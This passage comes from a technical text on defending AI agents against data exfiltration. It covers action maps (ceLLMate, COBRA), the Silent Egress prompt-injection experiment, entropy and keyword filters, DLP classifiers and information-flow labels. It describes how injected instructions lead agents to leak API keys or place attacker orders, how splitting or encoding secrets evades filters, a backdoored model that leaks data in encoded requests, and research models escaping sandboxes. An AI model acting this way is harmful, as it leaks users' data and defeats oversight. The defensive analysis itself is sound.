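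The services that a sandbox may contact also need protection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that research models escaped closed sandboxes through a package service they were allowed to reach. OpenAI has since strengthened its isolation. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the company also replaced the live internet with a stored copy of the web when training its most advanced models.

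## ceLLMate: rules on what a request does

Coder's rules could limit the support agent to creating and reading tickets because the example ticket service gives each operation its own method and path. Many services use the same path and method for every operation, so a rule on host, path and method must permit all operations or none. ceLLMate, a December 2025 research system for agents that use a web browser, has rules that permit or refuse actions instead, and it uses a map from requests to the actions they perform.

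### Requests whose meaning is in the body

The standard example is GraphQL, a language for requests to web services. According to GitHub's *Forming calls with GraphQL*, every operation in its GraphQL interface goes to `https://api.github.com/graphql`. Queries, which read data, and mutations, which change it, both normally use POST. A rule on host, path and method therefore can't distinguish these two request bodies:

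```
{"query": "query { viewer { login } }"}
{"query": "mutation { deleteIssue(input: {issueId: \"I_812\"}) { clientMutationId } }"}
```

The first asks for the user's account name and the second deletes a bug report.

A proxy that decrypts the request can read the body, but it must also interpret the contents correctly. *Sending Requests to a GraphQL API*, from the video game tournament platform start.gg, describes an optional `operationName` field in the body. A rule shouldn't rely on this name, because the client chooses it and could name a deletion `ReadIssue`. The HTTP method is even less reliable as a guide to what a request does on start.gg, which accepts GraphQL requests by both GET and POST, and on sites where a plain GET can change data.

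Browser agents add another difficulty, because they click and type while the page's own code writes most of the requests. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CELLMATE* that a click can open an email or delete it, depending on where it lands. When they blocked an agent's navigation tool from opening Hacker News, a technology news site, the agent looked for the site's top stories through the search engine DuckDuckGo. They therefore check HTTP requests, because a site receives a request to delete an email however the agent reached the button.

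### A map of actions and a list of policies

Under ceLLMate, each site publishes a map of its security-relevant actions, called an agent sitemap, at a known address. Each entry names an action, describes it in plain language and specifies the method, URL pattern and, where needed, body of the matching request. The researchers' examples include these:

| Request | Action |
|---|---|
| GET `www.amazon.com/gp/cart/view.html*` | View the cart |
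| POST `www.amazon.com/cart*` | Update the cart |
| POST `www.amazon.com/checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` | Place an order |
| POST `gitlab.com/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` | Add a login key to the user's account |

Because entries can match on the request body, a site that uses GraphQL could have separate entries for reading and deleting a bug report. A simple text pattern might miss a deletion that has unusual formatting or sits beside a harmless operation in the same request, so a reliable check would have to parse the GraphQL.

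The site also publishes policies, each of which allows one or more actions, denies them or allows them under a condition. One of the Amazon examples, `purchase_amount_leq`, allows an order only if the total is no more than a set amount. For each task, a model chooses from these policies and fills in values such as the amount. This is easier than writing rules from scratch, and researchers can check the model's choices against a list of correct ones.

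The model should choose the smallest set of policies that covers the task, but "smallest" isn't always well defined. Suppose one policy allows viewing and updating the cart, and another allows viewing the cart and placing an order. Both cover a task that only involves viewing the cart, and neither is contained in the other. Meng and colleagues avoid this by requiring that, for any two policies with sets of actions *A* and *B*,

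*A* ⊆ *B*, or *B* ⊆ *A*, or *A* ∩ *B* = ∅.

In other words, one set contains the other or they have no action in common.

For a request to a site that the task needs, the decision is then:

- If the request matches no entry on the map, allow it.
- If it matches an action that the chosen policies permit, and any condition holds, allow it.
- Otherwise, refuse it.

The first line departs from default deny. It lets pages load normally without an entry for every image and script, but it also lets through any dangerous action that the site's developers forgot to list.

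Requests to other sites fail unless the site's developers have listed those sites as trusted. The Amazon example lists image servers and every subdomain of an advertising service. These entries are ordinary domain rules, with the same weaknesses that wildcards caused in Claude Code's lists.

### A purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon if reviewers say it brews quickly and the total is no more than $50.

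1. A model reads the user's request and identifies the sites that the task needs, here only `amazon.com`. Had the user named no site, ceLLMate would have rejected the task.
2. ceLLMate fetches Amazon's policies. The model chooses the ones that allow the agent to view and update the cart, along with `purchase_amount_leq`, and sets the maximum to $50.
3. The user sees the chosen policies and the amount, changes them if necessary and confirms.
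4. A browser extension turns the policies into a table of decisions and checks every request from the agent's browser session against it.

The agent finds a coffee maker for $42, puts it in the cart and submits the order. The extension recognises the order from its method and URL, but the request contains only the items' identifiers, not the total. The map therefore also specifies where the total appears on the checkout page. The extension has already copied the total from there, and it allows the order because $42 is within the limit.

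Suppose a review contains a hidden instruction to buy a 56-inch television and ship it to the attacker's address, and the agent follows it. Changing the delivery address is an action on the map that no chosen policy permits, so the extension blocks it, as a path rule could have. If the agent orders the television anyway, a path rule could not distinguish that request from the coffee maker order, because both use the same method and match the same URL pattern. The extension blocks the television order because its total is above $50.

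The price check has two gaps. If an agent changes a quantity and immediately submits the order, the extension might check the old total because the page hasn't updated yet. Meng and colleagues propose delaying each action until the effects of the previous one have finished. The limit also applies to each order separately, so an attacker could have the agent place two orders of $49. To address this, they plan to support policies that depend on earlier actions.

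As a browser extension, ceLLMate can read requests before the browser encrypts them, so it doesn't need TLS interception. But it protects only the browser session it runs in and would miss requests from a command line. It also doesn't interpret WebSocket messages, which Google Docs and the design tool Figma rely on. Meng and colleagues leave this to future work because each site encodes such messages in its own way.

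### How accurately models choose policies

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 209 tasks: 149 on retail sites such as Amazon and eBay, 36 on travel sites such as Airbnb, and 24 on code-hosting sites such as GitLab. They adapted the tasks from a collection called WebBench, adding limits a real user might set, such as a maximum price. They wrote the policies for every site themselves, and two of the researchers independently chose the correct set of policies for each task. A separate test measured whether the models could identify the sites a task needs.

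| What the model had to get right | Tasks | Least accurate model | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the user named no site | 136 | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| The site, when the user named one | 205 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Policies, retail | 149 | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| Policies, travel | 36 | 94.4% | 100% |
| Policies, code hosting | 24 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Policies with values such as a quantity, retail | 32 | 81.3% | 96.9% |

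The paper's headline accuracy of above 94% measures only the choice of policies. A task also needs the right site and the right values. GPT-5.1 identified the site in 93.1% of one-site tasks and chose the right policies in 96.6% of retail tasks. If these errors are independent, it would get both right about 90% of the time.

Some mistakes came from confusing similar things, such as a wishlist and a shopping cart. When the researchers added guidance about each kind of site, all three models were correct on all 32 retail tasks with values. But they wrote the guidance after studying the models' mistakes and appear to have tested it on the same tasks, so accuracy on an unfamiliar site would probably be lower. Newer models may make up some of the difference.

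### Delay and attacks blocked

Meng and colleagues measured the delay ceLLMate adds to 11 automated navigation steps on GitLab, repeated 30 times in each condition. The steps took 13.93 seconds on average without ceLLMate. They took 7.2% longer with 100 entries in its table, 10.1% longer with 200 and 15% longer with 300. The result for 200 entries is probably the most realistic, because GitLab documents about 190 operations in its main programming interface. That is a delay of about an eighth of a second per step, which few people would notice when a model already takes time to choose each action.

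The extension follows fixed rules, so Meng and colleagues argue that one can calculate the highest possible success rate for a set of attacks once the policy is chosen. That rate depends on whether the site's policies are fine-grained enough and whether the model chose the right ones.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) later tested how much ceLLMate's maps add to a domain list. Their paper, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, presents a defence called COBRA, which includes a modified version of ceLLMate's proxy. They ran it against 21 attacks from WASP, a set of prompt injection tests, using ceLLMate's maps of GitLab and Reddit. Ilia Shumailov worked on both this paper and the ceLLMate paper.

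| Kind of attack | Attacks | Blocked with host rules only | Blocked with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a request to another domain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Performs a forbidden action on the same site | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Puts harmful text in a permitted action | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one case, the user asked for a comment on a GitLab issue, and the injected text contained an instruction to add a deploy key, which gives its holder access to a repository. Both requests go to the same host, so the host rule permitted both. With the map, COBRA allowed the comment and refused the key. The maps didn't stop the agent from completing any legitimate tasks. These results are good evidence for maps where they exist, but they cover only two sites, and the researchers prepared both maps in advance.

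### Who writes the maps

Meng and colleagues expect each site's developers to write its map. The developers already know which requests their site accepts and have a reason to protect their users, and the work is similar to documenting a programming interface. Tools could eventually generate maps from the frameworks developers use to build sites.

Zingrillo and colleagues are less confident because sites rarely publish such maps. Some sites may not want to make themselves easier for agents to use, perhaps because they earn advertising revenue from human visitors. The researchers built a tool that explores a site and drafts a map for someone to review. Without corrections, its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on various websites and 18 of 26 on Reddit. Missing operations matter more under ceLLMate than under COBRA, because ceLLMate allows any unlisted request to a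 permitted site.

Sites could instead offer agents named tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Meng and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen soon, and note that most websites took about two decades to adopt TLS. Maps are less work than a new interface, but they also depend on thousands of sites acting, so the TLS comparison weakens the case for ceLLMate too. Maps seem more practical for a company whose agent uses a few services. An administrator could write one for the support agent's ticket service in an afternoon if the service documents its requests.

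A map also has to be updated when its site changes. If Amazon moved address changes to a new URL and forgot to update its map, a request to change an address would match no entry and ceLLMate would allow it. Meng and colleagues argue that an incomplete map leaves the user no worse off than without ceLLMate, and that developers can correct it at any time. But a user who has confirmed a list of permissions will reasonably assume that everything else is blocked, and so may supervise the agent less closely.

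When COBRA has an approved map, it refuses any request that the map and the plan for the task don't cover. It also keeps a fingerprint of the approved map and asks the user to approve the map again if any part changes, even a description. An outdated map is then more likely to interrupt a task than to let an attack through. But users will have to give more approvals, and few will be able to judge a change in a list of URLs.

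### When the model chooses wrongly

If the model chooses too few policies, the task fails, and if it chooses too many, the agent gets permissions it doesn't need. Meng and colleagues point to two safeguards against excess permissions. The model receives only the user's request and the site's policies, so text planted on a web page can't influence its choice. The user also confirms the chosen policies before the agent starts.

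The first reply is stronger. An unnecessary permission does harm only if an attacker happens to want the action it allows, and an attacker who writes a malicious review can't cause the error. But many users' agents may read the same review, so even a rare error would expose some of them. Confirmation helps less if people approve by habit, as users of Claude Code often did. However, ceLLMate requests confirmation once per task rather than once per command.

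Both replies assume that the user wrote the request and stated each step clearly. "Follow the instructions on this page" doesn't qualify, because a stranger would then decide the task. Users also have to name the site rather than leave the agent to find a suitable shop.

COBRA's results suggest that writing rules from scratch carries a similar risk. Its model generates limits for each branch of a plan, and these were correct in 28 of the 30 cases checked. One of the two errors blocked a legitimate operation, and the other permitted an unauthorised one.

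### Private text in a permitted action

A policy that lets an agent comment on a GitLab issue doesn't restrict what the comment contains. An injected instruction could tell the agent to paste code from a private project into a comment on a public one, and the request would match the permitted action. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) raise the general objection in *SPIDES* that ceLLMate doesn't track whether confidential data or untrusted text influenced an allowed request.

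Meng and colleagues designed ceLLMate to restrict an agent's actions and explicitly left the flow of data between those actions out of scope. They suggest combining it with other defences, such as models trained to resist prompt injection.

Conditions can cover part of the gap when the data has a fixed form. An example policy for Airbnb compares a booking's city, dates and number of guests with what the user requested. This also limits what an attacker can send through those fields, since each value must match one the user supplied.

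Free text has no such expected value. If the support agent's ticket service had a map, the company could permit "create ticket" and refuse "delete ticket", even if both were POST requests to the same path. But a customer's birthdate in the ticket's description would still get through, as it would under Coder's rules, so the company would also need a way to recognise it.

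## The Silent Egress experiment: classifying data by inspecting requests

The most direct way to find a birthdate in a ticket is to read the ticket before the agent sends it. Companies already inspect content this way with data loss prevention (DLP) software, which scans outgoing messages and files for data such as card numbers. In February 2026, researchers at eBay tested two simple filters of this kind on an AI agent, alongside a domain list and several instructions to the model. No data got past either filter, but the results don't establish that the filters work.

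### A web page that asks for a key

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model, and always gave it the same task, summarising a web page. The agent fetched the page and added its title, description, body and link text to the model's input, which also contained invented private data such as an API key. The page included an instruction, disguised as a system requirement, to check the connection by requesting an address that ended with the user's API key. The researchers ran the server at that address and counted the requests it received.

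The Silent Egress experiment varied the instruction's place on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. It tested each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of them (88%). In 95% of those cases, its final answer gave the user no sign of the leak. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

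Checking the agent's answers would have missed almost every leak, which is good evidence for checking its requests instead. The 88% is a poor guide to other agents, though. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because the planted instructions were simple, but they also made the agent unusually easy to attack by putting the secret in plain view and using almost no system prompt. *The Framing Gap* tested the same model with other attacks and a policy against disclosure. The model leaked in 10% of trials when the attacks were plainly worded and in 62.5% when they presented the secret as a routine part of the task.

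### What each defence blocked

To compare defences, Lan and colleagues ran one version of the attack 30 times under each condition. In this version, the instruction was in the page's body and the secret was sent whole.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
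| Instruction and tags | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| Check for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | 0 |
| Everything together | 0 | 0 |

The instruction helped, but most attacks still succeeded. Adding the tags to it prevented three more leaks, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The domain list has the clearest result, since the agent tried to send the data every time and the list blocked every attempt. But the test was easy because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was plainly not on the list. They didn't test an attack that uses a permitted domain as a relay.

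The check for suspicious addresses blocks bare numeric addresses, a few domain endings such as `.xyz`, and paths that contain words like "steal" or "collect". The attacker's domain in this test ended in `.net`, which isn't on the list, so the check presumably worked because the researchers' server used the path `/collect`. A real attacker would pick another name.

The keyword filter has a similar problem. It blocks addresses that contain words such as "secret", "password", "token", "auth" or "api_key". The paper's sample secret, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, contains two of these words, but few real keys contain any. The filter would also block any page in a folder called `/authors/`, because "author" contains "auth".

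The study did not measure how many legitimate requests the filters would have blocked. Its reported false positive rate of zero comes from the control runs, which counted requests to the attacker's server.

### Why the attempts fell

The number of runs in which the agent attempted the leak fell from 30 to 7 with the keyword filter and to none with the entropy filter. The filters can't have caused this drop if they check a request only after the model has written it. Chance can't explain it either, because the undefended agent attempted the leak in all 30 runs here and in all 30 runs of the same attack in the main experiment.

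Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret under the keyword filter. But the filter would have missed such requests, so they would have reached the attacker's server, and none did. For the entropy filter, they suggest that the model avoids writing random-looking values when it is being monitored, but their description of the experiment doesn't mention telling the model about any monitoring.

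The researchers may have told the model about the filter, for example in the web tool's description, in which case they were testing another instruction to the model rather than a filter. Or the software may have counted an attempt only when a filter recognised one, which would leave the missing requests unexplained. Either way, the entropy filter had nothing to block in 30 runs, so its perfect score is not evidence that it can detect a secret.

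A better test would record an undefended agent's requests and run every filter on that same set. Running the filters on a large set of legitimate requests as well would give the missing false-alarm rates.

### What an entropy filter can detect

Random keys usually contain many different characters in roughly equal numbers, while words repeat a few common letters. Shannon entropy measures this. If character *i* makes up a fraction *pᵢ* of a string, the entropy is

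*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* bits per character.

A string that repeats one character has an entropy of 0. A string of *n* characters has the highest possible entropy, log₂ *n*, when all its characters are different.

Lan and colleagues' filter checks values longer than 10 characters in an address and blocks those with an entropy above 4.0. A string of 16 characters or fewer has an entropy of at most log₂ 16 = 4, so the filter checks values of 11 to 16 characters but can never block them. The same limit applies to strings of any length that use no more than 16 different symbols, including those in hexadecimal, a common format for keys.

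The sample secret has 20 characters. The letter E and the underscore each occur three times, and 14 other characters occur once, so

*H* = 2 × (3/20) × log₂(20/3) + 14 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 ≈ 0.82 + 3.03 = 3.85.

This is below 4.0, so the filter would let the paper's own sample secret through. The table applies both filters to that secret and to some other values, assuming that the keyword filter ignores capitalisation. (Base64 is a common way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters.)

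| Value in the request | Characters | Entropy | Keyword filter | Entropy filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SECRET_API_KEY_12345` | 20 | 3.85 | Blocks | Allows |
| The same secret in base64 | 28 | 4.09 | Allows | Blocks |
| A 128-bit key in hexadecimal | 32 | At most 4.00 | Allows | Allows |
| `SECR`, a piece of the secret | 4 | 2.00 | Allows | Allows |
| `Export fails with error 504 on large PDF files` | 46 | 4.16 | Allows | Blocks |

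The last row is a title that the support agent might well give a ticket. It scores higher than the secret because an ordinary sentence with capitals and digits uses many different characters. Lowering the threshold to catch the sample secret would block even more sentences. Lan and colleagues put typical API keys at 4.5 to 5.5 bits. The filter would catch those keys, but an operator would need to limit it to fields where nobody writes prose.

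### A secret in four pieces

When the planted instruction asked for the secret in four pieces instead of all at once, the share of runs with sensitive data in the first request fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting the secret gets past filters that inspect one request at a time. Splitting also made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 99% of runs when asked for the whole secret but in only 77% when asked for pieces, probably because the model had to keep count over several requests.

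The paper's leakage figures for split secrets are inconsistent. It reports a share of 0.263 for the first request but 0.158 for the first three together, which is impossible because a run with sensitive data in its first request also has it in its first three. The definition also counts any fragment of the secret as sensitive, so nearly every first piece should have counted if the software had applied that definition. The paper doesn't report how often all four pieces arrived, and its worked example splits the 20-character secret into four pieces of four characters, leaving out the last four characters.

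The researchers also did not run the filters against split secrets, but the conclusion follows from how they defined the filters. None of the four pieces contains a keyword, and the entropy filter ignores values that short.

To detect splitting, a proxy has to remember what the agent has already sent. It could join the values sent to each host during a session and inspect the result, which works if the pieces arrive in order and in plain text. Lan and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of requests per session. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' tools, describes pieces of data that aren't sensitive alone but become sensitive in combination. Neither measure helps much in that case. The support agent might mention a customer's job title in one ticket, the employer in another and the town in a third, which together may identify the customer even though no ticket includes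 a name.

### Encryption, encoding and compression

TLS interception removes only the connection's encryption. If a script in the sandbox encrypts a file before sending it, the proxy still cannot read its contents.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a design for agents on supercomputers, argues that data loss prevention (DLP) software works when a leak has a recognisable signature, but was not designed for a hijacked agent that sends data through a legitimate encrypted service. The paper proposes also checking whether the agent should have read the file or made the connection at all.

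Encoding is easier for an attacker than encryption, since a language model can do it without any tools. *The Framing Gap* tested a guard that searched each request for one known secret. With no guard, the model leaked the secret in 57% of trials across plain text and five altered forms. The guard stopped every plain-text leak, but 50% of all trials still leaked. The researchers then had the guard reverse those five alterations before searching, and leaks fell to zero. When they tried an encoding they hadn't prepared the guard for, the secret got through in all 20 trials.

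An attacker needs only one encoding that the defender didn't anticipate and the model can produce. Compression is somewhat easier to handle because most software uses a few standard formats. A proxy can unpack these and inspect the contents, with a limit on the unpacked size so that a small archive can't fill its memory. It can't open a password-protected archive, so the safe choice is to refuse the upload.

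Blocking everything that looks encoded would be simpler but is difficult in practice. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026), Zhang and Pei trained open-weight models to leak data when a question contained certain ordinary words about a topic. An attacker could publish such a model as a specialist assistant. When triggered, it reads the user's stored details and sends them, in encoded form, inside what looks like a normal search request. Across three models, the trigger worked in more than 94% of test questions, while scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%. The server that receives the data can also shape its replies so that the model asks the user for more details to leak as the conversation continues.

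This attack doesn't need a planted instruction, so a filter for prompt injection has nothing to detect when the first leak happens. The two commercial-style filters that Zhang and Pei tested couldn't have stopped it either, because they check the text that searches return, not outgoing requests. Zhang and Pei recommend flagging long opaque strings in outgoing requests, but they warn in their appendix that flagging encoded parameters causes many false alarms, because ordinary applications encode parameters all the time.

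### Reworded data

If a customer was born on 14 March 1988, a ticket could say that they "turned 38 on Pi Day this year", which gives the same information but matches no date format. The agent may write this without trying to hide the date, since language models often reword text.

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) measured how well pattern matching and entity recognition (software that marks names, places and the like) find private data in the traffic of agents that work together. They knew where each private value occurred, so they could count the misses.

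| Kind of private data | Examples | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive by content | Names, addresses | 85.0% |
| Recognisable by format | Account numbers, birthdates | 65.1% |
| Sensitive by meaning | Diagnoses, legal strategies | 36.0% |

The low figure for diagnoses is unsurprising, but the figure for account numbers and birthdates is surprising because a pattern should easily match a fixed format. Detection of these values also depended heavily on where they appeared. It was 85.3% in messages between agents but only 39.2% in the arguments of tool calls, the closest thing in the study to an outgoing request. A number in a structured field may lack the surrounding words that usually explain what a number in a sentence is.

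Some of these misses were easy to fix. Adding a pattern for local phone numbers raised their detection rate from 19.6% to 99.3%, but nobody can write such a pattern for a diagnosis.

### Files, images and delay

A filter can't search the text in a screenshot of a customer's record. The proxy would have to run text recognition on every image and similar tools on audio and video, and all of these tools make errors. Data can also be hidden in a file that looks and sounds normal. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* points out that DLP filters look for known secrets and don't check for data hidden this way.

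All of these checks must finish before the request leaves, so the proxy holds the whole body, including large uploads, while the agent waits. A small classifier adds little delay to a short message, but a large language model can add seconds.

The proxy also needs a rule for a check that fails or takes too long. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway, which inspects text before it reaches outside AI providers. If a check can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the request. This applies default deny to unknown data, but it also means that a fault in the checking software stops every application that depends on it.

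### The same data for different recipients

Even a perfect detector couldn't decide every case, because whether a request is appropriate can depend on where the data is going. The support agent may have good reason to send a birthdate to a service that verifies customers' identities but none to send the same birthdate to the ticket service.

Ogundoyin and Ikram compared several ways of acting on detected data. One removes everything the detector flags. Presidio, an open-source DLP tool, removes fixed types of data. Their own system, RECONS, checks who will receive each value and alters only the values that the recipient isn't allowed to have. They also tried a simpler version of RECONS that uses the same fixed list of permitted fields for every recipient.

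| Method | Forbidden values that still got through | Permitted values that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Remove everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Fixed list of permitted fields | 29.8% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.3% | 94.1% |

RECONS preserved far more permitted data than blanket removal, with almost the same level of leakage, but the fixed list did about as well as RECONS. The experiment is therefore good evidence for specifying what data is permitted, but weak evidence that the filter needs information about the recipient. It was a poor test of that need because all the permitted values came from 10 of the 405 test scenarios. Of the leaks that remained under RECONS, 95.5% were values that the detector had never flagged, so no rule about recipients could have prevented them.

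The decision function allow(*h*, *p*, *m*, *c*) can handle the recipient in principle, because it takes the host as an argument. Purpose is harder to handle. A customer's email address may be in a ticket because the customer asked for a reply, or because a planted instruction told the agent to put it there. The host, path, method, class and text are the same in both cases.

The payments company writes a separate policy for each application, since an application's purpose is usually narrower than an agent's. Its gateway can block a request, remove the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the original values in the reply. Removing data can prevent the model from doing its task. For example, it can't apply an age limit without a birthdate. Substitutes keep the format but don't work when the recipient needs the true value, as when a ticket service has to email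 the customer.

### Patterns and exact matching

A detector's recall is the share of sensitive items it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Patterns are fast, and an administrator can see why one matched. They work best when the format includes a check. For instance, the last digit of a payment card number depends on the others, so only one random number in ten passes. API keys often have no such check. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tools that search code for keys with patterns have high recall but low precision, because many harmless strings look like keys. The researchers trained a small language model to sort 3,000 strings that patterns had flagged. Half were real secrets, so accepting every string would have given a precision of 50%. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was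 0.985.

Exact matching compares a request with the company's own records, so it doesn't rely on guesses about what a secret looks like. It is very reliable for a long, unique value such as the company's API key, as long as the agent sends it unaltered. *The Framing Gap* warns that a test with an artificial secret shows almost no false alarms by design, because that string never occurs in ordinary text.

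Short values are a different matter. Suppose the company stores the last four digits of 50,000 customers' payment cards. Only 10,000 four-digit combinations exist, so if the digits are random, the share that belongs to at least one customer is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%.

Nearly every four-digit number in a ticket, such as a year, error code or port number, would then match someone's card. The company can avoid most of these false matches by comparing each request only with the records that the agent has read during the session. A given four-digit number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a single record by accident. But the request doesn't show which records the agent has read, so the proxy must get that information from another source.

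### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier judges what a value is from the words around it. In April, OpenAI (2026) released one called Privacy Filter, which labels eight kinds of data, including names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can inspect its data without sending it to anyone. In a sample output in the model card, Privacy Filter processed a one-line message in 65 milliseconds.

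OpenAI measured Privacy Filter's precision at 94.0% and its recall at 98.0% on a large set of synthetic text. On a more specialised set, its F1 score was only 54% until OpenAI trained it further on similar text, which raised the score to 96%. A company should therefore test such a tool on its own tickets before relying on the published figures. OpenAI says Privacy Filter may miss secrets that are in unfamiliar formats or split up by surrounding code. It may also flag harmless random strings and placeholders.

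Its eight labels are also fixed unless someone retrains it. None of them covers staff notes on a known fault, which the support company treats as internal, or a customer's diagnosis.

A general language model can judge these from a written description. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared several models on 2,250 agent-written messages that people had labelled. Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested a language model on 299 cases that simpler methods couldn't settle.

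| Detector | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | Synthetic text with personal data | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| gpt-4o | Agents' messages | 83.8% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Agents' messages | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Agents' messages | 98.1% | 77.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Unclear cases from agents' traffic | 93.8% | 90.9% |

Only the three rows on agents' messages are directly comparable. The newer GPT-5.5 missed far fewer disclosures than gpt-4o but raised many more false alarms. DeepSeek V4 Flash performed nearly as well as the larger models, and a company could run it on its own machines instead of disclosing every request to an outside provider for inspection.

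High accuracy on single items can also hide a higher failure rate on whole tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a system that replaces private fields before an agent's software handles them. Its detector found 99.2% of the private fields in the test, but tasks had about 45 such fields on average, and it found all of them in only 879 of 996 tasks (88%). If the misses had been spread at random, the figure would have been about 70%.

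### Few leaks among many requests

Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 requests a day and 10 of them contain a leak. A detector catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |

The company gets about 1,000 false alarms for 9 or 10 catches, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. In general, if a share *r* of requests are leaks, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then

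precision = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

These rates are realistic. Mistral-Small in Ogundoyin and Ikram's test had a recall of 93.8% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. Its precision was as high as 90.9% only because 32 of the 299 test cases were leaks. With 10 leaks in 100,000 requests, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.8%. Precision measured on a test set rich in sensitive data is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on ordinary traffic.

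The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half the alarms in this example to be correct. To demonstrate that rate, a company would need to run the detector on more than 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

Reviewing a day's alarms at three minutes each would take a person about 50 hours. If the company instead blocked every flagged request automatically, an agent that makes 50 requests in a task would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the errors are independent. Staff who see mostly false alarms will also be tempted to turn the detector off or raise its threshold.

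The 95% detection rate is optimistic too, because it applies to leaks like those in the test. An attacker can leak data in a form that the detector handles badly, as the encoding experiment in *The Framing Gap* showed.

Inspecting fewer requests helps more than a modest improvement in the detector. Suppose rules on hosts, paths and methods are enough to allow or block 99,000 of the 100,000 requests, and all 10 leaks are among the remaining 1,000. The detector still catches 9 or 10 of them, but it now raises only about 10 false alarms, so roughly half its alarms are correct.

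The support agent suits this approach because most of its requests read public manual pages or existing tickets. The company could limit inspection to the text of new tickets. It could match that text against the customer records the agent has just read, search it for card numbers and keys, and run it through a classifier on its own machines. These checks would block a birthdate copied from the record. They would probably miss "turned 38 on Pi Day" unless the proxy also had a provenance label recording that the agent wrote the sentence after reading a birthdate.

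## FIDES: labelling data at its source

A filter that searches for dates will miss "turned 38 on Pi Day", but the software that runs the agent can record that the model read a birthdate before writing that phrase. This record is a provenance label, which passes to anything derived from the data, so a policy can use it however the text is worded.

Microsoft researchers built FIDES, a system of this kind, in 2025. It stopped every attack in a standard test but also blocked many ordinary tasks.

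### Denning's lattice model

The idea goes back to 1976. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, observed that most access controls check who may open a file and ignore where its contents go afterwards. Denning's model gives every file, variable and user a security class. An arrow, *A* → *B*, means that information in class *A* may flow into class *B*, and an operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two sources. A program may store a value computed from *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ in a place *b* only if

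class(*a*₁) ⊕ class(*a*₂) ⊕ … ⊕ class(*a*ₙ) → class(*b*).

The combined class must be at least as restrictive as the class of each source. Otherwise a program that may not store *x* could set *y* to 0 and store *x* + *y*, which equals *x*. The combined class should also be no more restrictive than necessary, so ⊕ gives the least restrictive class that both sources can flow into. With a few further conditions, such as a finite number of classes, the classes form a lattice, and ⊕ is its "join".

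If the classes are ranked, the join of two classes is the higher one, as in the formula that gave a mixed ticket the highest class of any part. Denning's model also covers unranked classes, such as medical, financial and criminal records. A value computed from medical and financial records may go only to a place cleared for both.

Permitted flows also chain. If *A* → *B* and *B* → *C*, then *A* → *C*, so a system that checks every step has checked the whole sequence. This suits agents because the model chooses its steps as it goes and nobody can check the full sequence in advance.

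### Labels for the support agent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", or it can list everyone who may read the data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and data that an outsider could have written is untrusted.

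Combined data takes the more restrictive label of each kind. For lists of readers, this means that

readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

where ∩ keeps only the readers who are on both lists. The combination is untrusted if either part is.

Suppose the support company lets everyone read the manual, lets the ticket service read a customer's name and email, and keeps birthdates to itself. The rule then settles where a reply may go:

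| The reply draws on | Who may read it | To the ticket service | To the documentation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manual page | Everyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| The manual page and the customer's name and email | The company and the ticket service | Allowed | Refused |
| All of these and the birthdate | The company | Refused | Refused |

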